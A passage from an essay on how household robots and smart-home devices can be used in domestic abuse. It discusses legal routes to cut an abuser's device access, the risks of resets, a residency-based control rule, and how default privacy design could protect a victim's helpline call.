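This would resolve the deadlock over the doorbell, but the request must include evidence of the abuse, such as a police report or a social worker's affidavit, though no conviction is necessary. It must also include evidence that the victim has exclusive legal possession or control of the device, such as a restraining order or divorce decree. The law therefore mainly helps the partner who keeps the device. If Ben still lives with Ana and the robot she bought, he probably can't show that he has exclusive possession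 or control. If he moves out and leaves the robot behind, he doesn't control it either, and it may still hold months of information about him.

A reset removes every account holder, and on a robot it could also erase Ruth's medicine reminders and the logs that Ben needs as evidence. If a reset requires only physical access, Cal could use it too, and so could an abuser who wanted to remove a joint administrator.

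Stephenson and colleagues propose a more general rule, with exceptions for children and guests. Anyone who lives in a home should be able to control the devices that can monitor or control it, and should lose that ability when they move out. This rule would end an absent abuser's access without a court order, though they note that it may conflict with legal ownership. If Ana fled the house, control of a robot she had paid for would pass to Ben. The person who leaves should therefore be able to have information about them deleted, whoever keeps the robot.

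None of this helps much while the couple still live together. Abusers often notice changes to a device, and a missing tracker or a new password can lead to worse abuse. One woman removed a tracker from her car, but another appeared days later, and she eventually found more than ten. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* warns support workers not to assume a victim is safe when physically alone, because devices in the home may be monitoring them. If Ben phones a helpline from the kitchen, a robot that remembers overheard conversations could expose him.

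If Ben used a private setting to stop the robot from recording him, or asked it to delete its record of the call, Ana might notice the gap in its memory. If the robot had never kept such records about any adult, Ben could make the call without changing a setting or deleting anything, so Ana would see no change.
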